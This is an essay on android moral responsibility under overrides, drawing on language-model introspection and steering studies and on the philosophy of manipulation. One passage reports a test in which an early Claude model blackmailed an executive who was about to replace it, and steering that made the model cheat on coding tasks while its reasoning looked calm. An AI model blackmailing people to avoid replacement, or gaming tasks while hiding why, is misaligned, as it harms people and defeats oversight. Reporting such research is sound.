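Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar separation between detecting a change and locating it. They changed a model's activations at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model which position, if any, they had altered. One small group of components influenced whether the model reported a change, and another, in a later layer, helped select the position. But an android might know when its anger began without knowing who or what caused it.

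### Mistaking the source

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) identifies a weakness in Lindsey's test. Whenever he injected a concept, he both altered the model's activations and put the model in an unusual state, so a model that could detect only the unusual state would still have passed.

Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had done well on the simpler test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported these instructions as injections. When the models could choose between an injection, manipulation by text and no manipulation, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models to tell injections from text manipulation, but success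 on Lindsey's test doesn't show that they already can.

In "Descent", Data would need to distinguish the feelings that Lore sends him from Lore's argument, because he has reason to discount the feelings but ought to weigh the argument. If he knows only that he is in an odd state, he may discount both or neither.

An injected concept can also seem like something in the outside world. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that process images as well as text. They showed each model an image, injected an unrelated concept in some trials, and asked what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

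Only Gemma 3 27B named injected concepts reliably more often than steering alone would explain. When the researchers showed it a plain grey image and asked about injected thoughts, it reported and named the concept, without claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. When they asked instead for the first word that came to mind, it gave the injected word only 3.3% of the time, so how often it named the concept depended on the question.

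But if the image showed a different object, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With the grey image, it claimed to see the injected object in 22.7% of trials, and doubling the strength of the injection raised this to 51%. An android with a strong override might make a similar mistake about its feelings, hearing an insult in whatever its colleague said instead of reporting that something had made it angry.

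The opposite mistake happened too. When the researchers reworded the instructions, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects, although nobody had injected anything. For a picture of a dog, for example, it reported the thought "loyalty".

Lindsey found that a model can also be wrong about what it intended. He put a random word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant to use the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect, which suggests that the model relied on some record of its earlier state.

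A judge may have trouble relying on an android's own account of its actions. If someone plants an intention in the android before making it act, it may sincerely claim the act as its own, as Delgado's patient did when he said he was looking for his slippers.

### Knowing one's own habits

An override that had influenced an android for years might produce no sudden change for the android to notice. The android could still know its own resulting character.

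Jan Betley and colleagues tested something similar in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). As Lindsey describes their work, they trained models to make risky choices and then asked them how they chose between lotteries. The models could say that they were risk-seeking. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour changed their predictions when the researchers changed that behaviour.

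Such a model can describe the effects of the interference, but it may have no information that anyone interfered. A man can know that he is quick-tempered without knowing that lead in his water made him so. A remote trigger is even harder to notice, because the android may never have observed its own behavior when someone activates the trigger.

### Resisting while the steering continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary things while steering them towards unrelated subjects. They counted how often a model broke off, started again and gave a better answer while the steering was still on.

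Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of 4,877 trials, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. In one example, the researchers asked Llama how to calculate a probability while they steered it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability fairly well, although it included an irrelevant law of optics.

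Llama recovered more often when the researchers told it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, it recovered in 14.8% of trials. Most of the improvement came from more frequent attempts rather than better ones.

Llama seems to have detected the problem mainly from the text it had already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic beginning, it tried to correct itself more often than the steered model did and nearly always succeeded. But after a correction, the steered model stayed on topic better than the new text alone could explain, so something else also helped.

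An android could also resist by watching what it does. It might hear itself shouting, realise that this is unlike it and leave the room. That could work against an override that builds up over several minutes, but it would come too late if the android's first unusual act was to punch someone.

An android that is better at detecting an override may not be better at resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect steering. The best detected 95.5% of injected concepts it hadn't been trained on and named 71.2% of them, with no false alarms. The researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave those wrong answers more often than before the detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

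The experiment shows that a model can be very good at detecting interference and still do what the interference pushes it to do. So if an android says "Someone has turned up my chip" and then throws a chair, its warning is weak evidence that it could have stopped. The experiment doesn't show that noticing an influence makes anyone more vulnerable to it. Under strong steering, the untrained models often produced nonsense, which didn't count as the planted answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. The training itself also did some damage, as one model complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%.

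### Steering an emotion

Emotion concepts are a closer parallel to an emotion chip than a concept such as dust is. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions and extracted a pattern of activations for each emotion.

Adding these patterns changed the model's stated preferences among activities. The researchers rated the activities on an Elo scale, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

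Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarises the work, also describes a blackmail test. The model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding "desperate" raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate anger also led to more blackmail, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret to blackmail him.

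In programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly, steering it toward "desperate" made it cheat more. Some of its written reasoning was calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation. If an emotion chip worked like this, a judge could read an android's account of its reasons and find nothing odd.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that these patterns may represent the situations in the stories rather than the emotions. The "desperate" pattern might then work more like false information that the model has run out of options. This difference would affect an android's excuse. If a chip convinces the android that it has run out of options, its excuse is a mistaken belief, as it is for the host who doesn't know the sugar is poison. If the chip makes it feel desperate while it knows it is safe, its excuse depends on how far it could control the feeling.

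Anthropic doesn't claim the model feels anything, and a correct report of an injected concept wouldn't prove it does. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high. The rule might be right every time, but nobody would think it experienced the change or even monitored its own states in any interesting sense.

The android in the question, by contrast, is assumed to have the mind of an ordinary adult, so Opus 4.1's 20% doesn't estimate how often Data would notice Lore's signal. The experiments are more useful as evidence that detecting, naming, locating and resisting interference are separable abilities, and as a guide to designing a test.

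### People miss outside causes too

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face they found more attractive, and then asked why. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to show participants the face they had rejected. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported only 13% of these swaps. In most of the others, they seemed to accept the wrong face and gave reasons for choosing it. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

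*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version of the choice blindness experiment in Singapore, where participants reported 16.9% of the swaps at the time. They were more likely to notice a swap if they had already caught one, or if they had been sure of their choice. The swaps also shifted their preferences towards the faces they thought they had chosen, but the effect was gone when the researchers retested them days or weeks later.

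The detection rate depends on what counts as noticing. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents reported about a tenth of the swaps when they happened, but the rate was over half when based on what they said afterwards. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, and others may have realised only when asked. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* counted both kinds of report and found that 60 participants detected 34.4% of swaps between neutral faces but 17.8% of swaps between sad ones.

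We can't compare these figures directly with Lindsey's 20%. He warned the model about injections, but nobody warned the participants about swaps. He also altered the model's internal activity, while the psychologists altered only what people saw after they had chosen. Still, ordinary adults can explain choices they never made and sound sincere, so an android that does the same after an override hasn't shown that it lacks an adult's mind.

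### A test for an android

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) provides a useful model because it scores different abilities separately. After each change to a model, it asks whether anything changed, how sure the model is, where the change occurred, what kind of thing changed and what the change took away. An engineer could adapt this for an android with an emotion chip:

1. While the chip is off, get the android's consent and agree on harmless settings, such as mild irritation during a card game.
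2. Mix three kinds of trial in random order. In some, the chip causes irritation. In others, the chip stays off but another player cheats, which gives the android an ordinary reason to be irritated. In the rest, nothing happens. The person asking the questions shouldn't know which is which.
3. Ask the android whether anything has changed, how sure it is, what has changed and what caused it. Ask in some trials before it has done anything, so that it can't infer the answer from its own behaviour.
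4. Set the chip against something the android wants to do, such as being patient with a beginner. Record whether it keeps to its aim, stops or asks for help, and compare it with an identical android that has no chip.
5. Repeat the test at different strengths, with unfamiliar kinds of interference, and on some ordinary days when the android isn't expecting it, if it has agreed to that.

Testing unfamiliar kinds of interference is important because training can teach an agent to detect only a narrow range of it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that a model trained on one kind of steering pattern detected almost no patterns that pointed in a very different direction.

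A judge also needs to know how common interference is. Suppose an android detects 44.7% of interferences and gives false alarms 0.3% of the time, which are roughly Gemma's rates in the test with images. If someone interferes on one day in a thousand and the engineer asks once a day, the chance that a reported interference is real is only

(0.001 × 0.447) / (0.001 × 0.447 + 0.999 × 0.003) ≈ 0.13.

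A report of interference should therefore lead to an inspection rather than an immediate acquittal. Silence is only weak evidence that there was no interference. If the chance of interference was 50% before the engineer asked, it falls only to about 36% when the android reports nothing.

The most serious error would be to let the override affect the test. Whoever can make an android angry may also be able to make it confident that the anger is its own, as Data seemed to be when he told his friends he was no longer their puppet. The engineer should therefore check the android's answers against a record of the chip's activity that neither the android nor the trigger-holder can alter.

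## Whether being designed already reduces agency

Suppose La Forge removes every override from Data, so that nobody can summon him or send him anger by carrier wave. Soong still built him and decided what he would care about when he was first switched on. If that alone makes Data unfit for praise and blame, removing the overrides won't give him the same agency as Riker.

Most arguments that robots can't be responsible name something robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and an engineer can always reply that a later model will have it. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) avoid this reply by imagining a robot that is already conscious and has emotions. It can also reflect on its values, keep the ones it finds best supported by reasons, and foresee the consequences of its actions. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that this robot may still not be responsible,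 because of how it came to have these capacities. An android with the mind of an ordinary adult is such a robot, so the argument applies to Data even without overrides.

### Ann, Beth and the devil

Hakli and Mäkelä take their historical view from Mele, who set it out in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but she values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers who give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows what was done. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

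Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since they now have the same psychology in every relevant respect, the difference must lie in how they acquired it.

Mele explains what went wrong with Beth using the term *pro-attitude*, which covers values, preferences and desires. A pro-attitude is *practically unsheddable* if the agent can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and can't bring about conditions in which she could. It is *compelled*, in the sense used here, if she also didn't arrange this herself, and Beth didn't. If a man pays a hypnotist to make his dislike of cigarettes permanent, the dislike may still be authentically his, because he arranged for it to be permanent.

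Hakli and Mäkelä's argument then runs as follows:

1. Grant the robot every capacity that responsibility requires.
2. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree, and autonomy depends partly on how the agent got its values.
3. A value isn't authentically an agent's own if it is compelled.
4. Designers must build at least one goal into a robot, or it will do nothing.
5. The robot can't shed this goal and didn't arrange to have it.
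6. So the goal is compelled, and the robot isn't responsible for the actions that are rooted in it.

One could object that Beth had values for the brainwashers to destroy, while the robot had none. Mele had already considered a similar case, in which a devil creates an agent with unsheddable values from the beginning. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's control over its mind, because the agent had no such control before it existed, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä say the robot's designers are in the same position as the devil.

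They don't think learning helps. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher score. It may end up doing things that surprise its designers, but somebody had to decide what earns a score, and that decision guides everything it learns. Without some such goal, nothing would drive it to learn.

In 2016 Hakli and Mäkelä were fairly cautious, saying that having all the capacities was "not necessarily" enough and that they were diagnosing an intuition rather than settling the matter. Their later *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues more firmly that robots, as products of engineering, can't be autonomous in the sense that responsibility requires, and that they can't share responsibility with human partners either.

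This argument is about autonomy and responsibility. Beth is still an agent, like the brainwashed person in Richter's example, and so is a robot with all the capacities in step 1. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, Data without his overrides has as much agency as Riker but deserves neither praise nor blame for what he does.

If being designed excuses Data, it excuses Lore equally, because Lore is an android too. Nobody was controlling Lore when he took over Data's feelings and planned to destroy biological life, and most viewers blame him for what Data did.

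### Values the android can't give up

The weak point is the move from a built-in goal to everything the robot goes on to do.

Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this happening to a robot. But they have granted that the robot can reflect critically on its values and adopt better ones, so such a change shouldn't be hard to imagine.

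Hakli and Mäkelä could insist that at least one goal would survive the robot's reflection, but the same may be true of the mercenary. Something made him uneasy about killing, perhaps a dislike of other people's pain that he had before he could talk. He never chose this dislike and may be unable to shed it. They can't reply that nature gave him the dislike while engineers gave the robot its goal, because they accept that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent. So either the mercenary isn't responsible for becoming a peace activist, or an agent can be responsible for what develops from a compelled value.

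I think the second is much more plausible, though it depends on what the value is. Suppose two androids each have one goal they can't give up. One has to please Soong. It can learn languages and make friends, but it will drop any friend Soong dislikes. The other has to find out what there is good reason to do, and do it. It might decide that Soong is vain and refuse to visit him. The android that must please Soong does seem like Beth, but I find it hard to see what the other has lost, since nobody thinks a woman is less autonomous because she can't stop caring about reasons.

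Removing a recall circuit from the android that must please Soong would make little difference, because a friendly letter from him would have the same effect as the recall signal. An inspector who looked only for separate devices would then find nothing wrong with the android.

Philosophers have argued about a similar case, artificial people built to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, describes Chomanski's argument that making such servants is manipulative because the programmers leave them hardly any chance of choosing another career. Chomanski doesn't conclude that the servants lack autonomy, since he judges autonomy by their present state of mind. These views are consistent because a person can be responsible for what she does even if her maker did something wrong in designing her.

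### Design as hidden manipulation

Simon Courtenage (2023) also likens design to manipulation, but without using Mele's account of compelled values. He separates restrictions on what someone can choose from interference with how he chooses. Restrictions alone needn't excuse anyone, as in Frankfurt's example of Jones. But suppose X wants Z to suffer, and has secretly planted beliefs and desires in Y that make it impossible for Y even to think of sparing Z. Y still does what he wants when he harms Z, but he isn't responsible for it. Kane calls this *covert nonconstraining control*.

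Courtenage thinks every machine is permanently in Y's position. People design a machine to achieve their own goal, and to be sure of achieving it, they have to decide what the machine will want and how it will weigh its options. Adding randomness wouldn't free the machine, since a machine that follows a coin toss because of its design hasn't chosen to rely on the coin. Letting it rewrite its own program wouldn't free it either, because it would have to judge any revision by the standards of the original design, and the same would apply to the next revision.

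But people revise their values in much the same way. A woman who decides to be less ambitious does so because of other things she cares about, and some of those came from her parents. If the machine is excused because it had to start from values it didn't choose, so is she. Courtenage thinks a company can be responsible, even though its founders designed it, because its human members bring in free will from outside the design. That reason would fail if starting from unchosen values meant that people had no free will either.

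He could answer that nobody designed the woman, but he would then need to explain why that difference between her and the machine matters.

Courtenage concedes that a robot with a weak enough design might be free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't say how weak the design has to be. His example is a robot built with only the general aim of making people happy by being happy itself, and left to learn how. Data probably qualifies if any machine does, because an android that can weigh any consideration an adult can isn't tied to a particular job.

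### Turning the argument on humans

If being designed excuses an agent, the same reasoning may excuse people whom nobody designed. A *manipulation argument* starts with a manipulated agent who seems not to be responsible. Its next premise is that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from a person in a deterministic world, and its conclusion is that such a person isn't responsible either.

Pereboom's version has four cases. In each of them a man called Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Plum has the desires he wants to have, no irresistible urge drives him, and he is generally able to control his behaviour by moral reasons. Only the cause of his selfish reasoning changes:

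1. Neuroscientists manipulate his brain when he is an adult.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life, intending that he would one day reason his way to this decision.
3. His household and community trained him rigorously when he was too young to resist.
4. He had a normal upbringing, in a universe where everything is physical and earlier states determine everything that happens.

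Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum in the first case, then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. The first two differ mainly in when the scientists programmed Plum, and Pereboom thinks it can hardly matter whether they did it a few seconds before the murder or forty years before. If he is right, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

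An argument by small steps can hide a difference that builds up gradually, the way a man can go bald one hair at a time. Mele's zygote argument avoids this problem because it has only one step. Diana, a being with enormous knowledge and power, lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, choosing each atom's place, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie will be an ideally self-controlled person who deliberates rationally, judges that the act is best, and does it for that reason.

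The argument's premises are that Ernie isn't responsible for the act and that his origin doesn't differ in any relevant way from that of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that no ordinary person in such a universe is responsible.

Mele thinks compatibilists should accept that the two origins don't differ significantly, and should therefore regard Ernie as responsible. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele's theory. Diana settled more about Ernie than any engineer could about a robot. But she didn't override values he already had, and nothing in the story prevents him from changing the ones he started with. Mele's condition rules out compelled values, and design isn't part of it.

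Hakli and Mäkelä reply to the comparison with humans that the trouble is the kind of determination, not determination as such. Gudmunsen points out that this doesn't answer Frankfurt and Fischer, who agree that determination as such is harmless and would still hold Ernie responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä need a difference between designed agents and ordinary people that matters for responsibility.

### Blaming Plum or telling the cases apart

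Michael McKenna named the two ways a compatibilist can answer Pereboom. In a *hard-line reply*, the compatibilist accepts that the cases are alike and holds the manipulated agent responsible. In a *soft-line reply*, the compatibilist finds a relevant difference between the cases. Pereboom writes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that soft-liners think Plum is responsible in some cases and not in others, because some cases fail a condition that a compatibilist could plausibly set.

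McKenna doubts that the soft line can succeed, because Pereboom can rewrite a case to remove whatever difference someone finds. McKenna suggests working backwards from the fourth case, where Plum is an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world. Whether such a man is responsible is the question in dispute. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, a reader who is undecided about this Plum shouldn't be sure that the Plum of the first case is not responsible.

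Pereboom answers that we usually don't see the causes of what people do. Manipulation makes those causes visible, so our reaction to the first case may be better informed than our everyday habit of blaming murderers. This seems to me about as good as McKenna's argument, and I don't know how to choose between the two starting points without already having a view about determinism.

The hard line has a more specific problem when it is used to judge overrides. It implies that Beth is responsible for her new way of life, a claim that McKenna himself has called "jarring". Like Frankfurt's account, it also has the odd result that an android with an emotion chip loses its excuse once the chip makes it approve of its cruel desire.

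Kristin Demetriou defended a soft line in 2010, arguing that the story of the programmed Plum is vague about how tightly the scientists control him. If their program forces each selfish conclusion on him, his own reasoning doesn't produce the decision. He then fails the conditions for responsibility that compatibilists already set, so they can excuse him without excusing everyone in a deterministic world. If the program only gave him a selfish temperament, which he then developed himself, it is much less clear that he should be excused.

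Pereboom can reply that he means the gentler kind of programming and that Plum still isn't responsible. A soft-liner then has to find another difference or, like Fischer, treat the cases separately. Fischer excuses Plum if the scientists manipulate his brain in adulthood, because the process that led to the murder wasn't his own. He holds Plum responsible if they programmed him at the start, because a process can be someone's own even though others put it there.

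Pereboom seems right that the timing itself is irrelevant, but scientists who interfere with an adult push aside values he already has, while scientists who program a newborn supply the only character he has ever had. Lore's carrier wave differs from Soong's original work on Data in the same way.

### Strong and weak programming

Matheson (2012) applies this difference to androids in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines*. He sets aside Pereboom's first case and begins with the programmed Plum, asking what "programming" means.

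Bert has *strong* programming that makes him reason selfishly. If someone encourages him to think of others and he is about to have an unselfish thought that might change him, the programming blocks it and makes him reason selfishly instead. Cathy has *weak* programming. When she was very young, programmers arranged her brain to resemble the infant brain of someone who grew up selfish. She takes part in her own development from then on. She will probably become selfish too, but a kind friend could change her.

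Matheson argues that manipulation removes responsibility when it overrides something in the agent's character. Bert's programming overrides his attempts to think differently, while Cathy's gave her the character she began with and so had nothing to override. Matheson concludes that an android that resembles a human can be responsible, because its programming would be weak.

He illustrates overriding with two other stories. In one, an armed robber forces John to take money from a restaurant till. In the other, aliens take control of Alice's mind and make her read a novel she couldn't get round to. Alice has lost control of her thinking, while John is still thinking well and gives in because he wants to live. Matheson's account fits Alice and Bert better than it fits John.

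Matheson suggests that people who excuse Cathy are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that she has a soul and that the programming suppresses it. He adds an argument from David Shoemaker that souls wouldn't matter even if they existed. We recognise people from one day to the next, and hold them responsible, without checking whether they have souls or have kept the same ones. So what matters for responsibility must be their bodies and psychology.

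The claim about souls is weaker than the rest of his argument. People can have reasons to excuse Cathy that don't require a soul. Some think that people deserve blame only if they are the ultimate source of their character, and that nobody ever is. This is close to Pereboom's position, and his fourth case stipulates that everything is physical. Others may think it unfair to blame Cathy for a selfishness that someone planned for her, or suspect that she couldn't shed it if she tried, as with the values that Mele's devil installs.

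Matheson could say that such people still picture a real Cathy underneath the programming, whatever they claim to believe. Some of them probably do, but that is a guess about their psychology, and surveys would test it better than reflecting on Cathy would.

His distinction is useful even if we don't assume a soul. It concerns what happens when the agent tries to change, not who shaped it or when. Data's ethical program could be either weak or strong programming. If it gave him an early concern for others, which he has since examined and extended, it is weak, much like a good upbringing. If it blocks any line of thought that leads towards harming someone, it is strong, even if the results are kind. Data would then deserve less credit for sparing La Forge, since he couldn't have seriously considered any reason to go on.

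Some cases fall between Cathy's and Bert's. Matheson supposes that nothing in Cathy's surroundings encourages unselfishness. If her programmers also choose her school and friends, and remove anyone who might be a good influence, they could keep her selfish almost as reliably as Bert's programming does, without changing her brain again. Matheson thinks this affects only how responsible she is, but it might still reduce her responsibility a great deal.

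### Ruthless by design

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, say that Hakli and Mäkelä are asking about the wrong kind of blame. Altehenger et al. imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. On a dark, narrow lane, he finds a man lying in the road. Travis can't drive round him, stopping would cost time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi that also aims only at profit, reasons the same way in the same situation and runs the man over too.

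Travis is ruthless, and it is fitting to disapprove of him. According to Altehenger and colleagues, this is true even if he couldn't have helped becoming ruthless, whether because he had a terrible childhood or because evil neuroscientists manipulated him. His history might make it unfair to punish him, but it wouldn't make him any less ruthless. They say the same of Tesber, whose engineers chose its aim. This is blame in the *attributability* sense: judging an agent badly because of what its conduct expresses. It doesn't imply that the agent deserves to suffer.

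A taxi may not care about anything, in which case calling it "ruthless" is only a figure of speech. Lore is a better example because he is supposed to have the mind of an adult. He is cruel regardless of who made him, and his victims can disapprove of him without studying how he was built.

The view that history never matters is less convincing for an override. While Data's ethical program is off, his indifference to La Forge's life looks as ruthless as Travis's indifference to the man in the road. On that view, Data is ruthless for those hours and stops being so when the prisoners send their pulse. That may be true of his conduct, but his indifference came from the interference and not from his settled character. Lore's cruelty, by contrast, is there whenever anyone deals with him.

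### What the maker would have to do

Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. It compares philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's and concludes that each allows a designed agent to be responsible. But the replies place different constraints on the designer, some more severe than others.

Gudmunsen took a harsher view of design in his earlier thesis. He argued that an agent isn't responsible for an act if somebody else's action is its *causal source*, roughly the earlier factor on which the act most reliably depends. He adapted this idea from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who use it to separate manipulators from ordinary influences. He counts only other agents as disqualifying sources, so a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes is still to blame, even though the pothole may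 be the stronger cause.

On this test, most designers would undermine the autonomy of what they build. Gudmunsen thought random or evolutionary design could avoid this, and that evolution was more achievable. An engineer might let artificial organisms evolve, so that no person's decisions were the causal source of the organisms' behaviour. He also limited what counts as design. If a scientist edits one gene to protect a child from cancer, that purpose explains hardly any of the child's later behaviour, so the child isn't a designed agent.

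The theories themselves suggest what a maker would have to do to build a responsible android, and what an override would then change:

| Theory | What the maker must do | Android without an override | Android with an override in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: the agent endorses the desire it acts on | Build an agent that can reflect on its desires and take sides among them | Responsible | Excused if a trigger moves its body; responsible if a chip gives it a desire that it endorses |
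| Fischer: the act comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive process | Install reasoning that responds to reasons, let the android come to see itself as the source of its acts, and don't replace the process later | Responsible | Excused for what the substituted process produces |
| Mele: the values behind the act aren't compelled | Leave the android able to revise its values | Responsible, unless the act is rooted in a value it can't shed | Excused if the override moves its body or gives it a motive that it can't shed |
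| Gudmunsen's thesis: no other agent is the causal source | Keep the maker's decisions from being the causal source of later acts | Responsible only if its design is loose enough or it evolved | Excused if the trigger-holder is the causal source |

An incompatibilist who believes in free will would add that the android's choices must not be determined. A random number generator wouldn't be enough by itself, for the reason Courtenage gives, and neither would random events in a human brain. If Pereboom is right that nobody deserves blame in the most demanding sense, Data and Riker are again equal.

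An idle override doesn't change any of these verdicts, because it plays no part in producing what the android does.

For Frankfurt and Fischer, then, Data without an override can have as much agency as Riker. On Mele's condition, it depends on whether Data can outgrow what Soong gave him about as well as Riker can outgrow his upbringing. La Forge could test this by giving Data strong reasons to abandon one of his oldest values. Data might weigh the reasons and either change his mind or disagree. If he fails to follow the argument whenever it goes against the value, La Forge has probably found another override that was there from the start.

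## Comparing an override with ordinary influences on people

Nobody can summon Riker with a signal, but outside influences still affect what he does. He might snap at an ensign because he slept badly, or volunteer for a dangerous mission because his father taught him to despise caution. Someone who wants to blame Data for what he did under Lore's carrier wave could object that something triggers everyone's behavior, so if a bad night doesn't excuse Riker, the wave shouldn't excuse Data.

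The objection is right that outside causes are normal. It fails only if an override differs from tiredness and upbringing in some way that matters to responsibility. Six differences look plausible:

- another mind intends the result;
- the influence bypasses reasoning;
- the effect comes on demand;
- the effect is reliable;
- the influence is hidden; and
- the agent can't resist it or unlearn it.

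All six have exceptions, and some of the best exceptions come from ordinary life and medicine.

### Ordinary and global manipulation

Suppose Irving wants Tonya to do something she has decided against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics he might try, such as charming her, nagging her, making her feel guilty, sulking, or making her doubt her own judgement. He could also put her in an emotional state that makes his plan look better than it is, which is roughly what Lore does to Data by other means. The encyclopedia distinguishes these tactics, which it calls *ordinary manipulation*, from the *global manipulation* in thought experiments about free will, where someone reprograms most or all of a person's mental states by brainwashing, brain engineering or supernatural power.

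Philosophers usually excuse the victim of global manipulation, but few have asked whether ordinary manipulation also makes people slightly less free. An emotion chip would be a good test case because it alters the mind directly, as global manipulation does, but may change only one feeling for an hour.

Arguments and threats leave Tonya's reasoning intact. If Irving gives her an argument, she can look for the mistake in it. If he threatens her, she can weigh the threat, and she may have an excellent excuse for giving in, which is that it was the reasonable thing to do. Data's excuse in "Descent" is different because he couldn't give his reasons their normal weight.

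Advertising is harder to classify. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one moment and orange squash the next. If that were accurate, an advertiser would be something like a trigger-holder. But the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that its critics vastly overestimate its power. According to the encyclopedia, subliminal messages and hypnosis are also almost certainly much weaker than people imagine.

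Moods and hormones affect people's behavior every day without going through their reasoning. A hungry man can become irritable without deciding to, and an overactive thyroid gland can make someone anxious and short-tempered for months before a doctor finds the cause. People usually make some allowance for behavior with these causes, but they still expect an apology for it.

Upbringing changes people far more than a mood does, and it begins before a child can assess anything. But most parents also teach their children to ask questions, so as adults the children can question what their parents taught them.

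A trigger-holder can't justify causing Data's feelings just by pointing out that they will always have some cause. Defenders of *nudges*, which are subtle influences meant to help people choose better, have made a similar argument, that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't justify what he did.

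The example shows what is wrong with the trigger-holder's conduct, but it doesn't show that his intention excuses Data. The rival has the same excuse for missing his interview whether the man pushed him on purpose or stumbled into him.

### Drugs that can make people gamble

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease resemble an emotion chip much more closely. Patients with the disease lose brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. These drugs, called *dopamine agonists*, imitate dopamine and help patients move. But as Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026) explain in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*, they also stimulate dopamine receptors in the mesolimbic pathways, which are part of the brain's reward system. Some patients develop *impulse control disorders*, in which they gamble, shop, seek sex or binge on food in ways they can't easily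 control.

Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, studied 3,090 patients. They selected them at random from people with appointments at specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson*, and used an interview to diagnose four disorders. The people who rated the patients didn't know which drugs they were taking. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives the rates:

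| Current disorder | Patients taking a dopamine agonist | Patients not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 10 of every 17 affected patients on the drugs would not have had a disorder without them. A judge who knew only that a gambler was taking a dopamine agonist could then say, without much confidence, that the drug was probably responsible. The other 83% of patients on these drugs had none of the four disorders.

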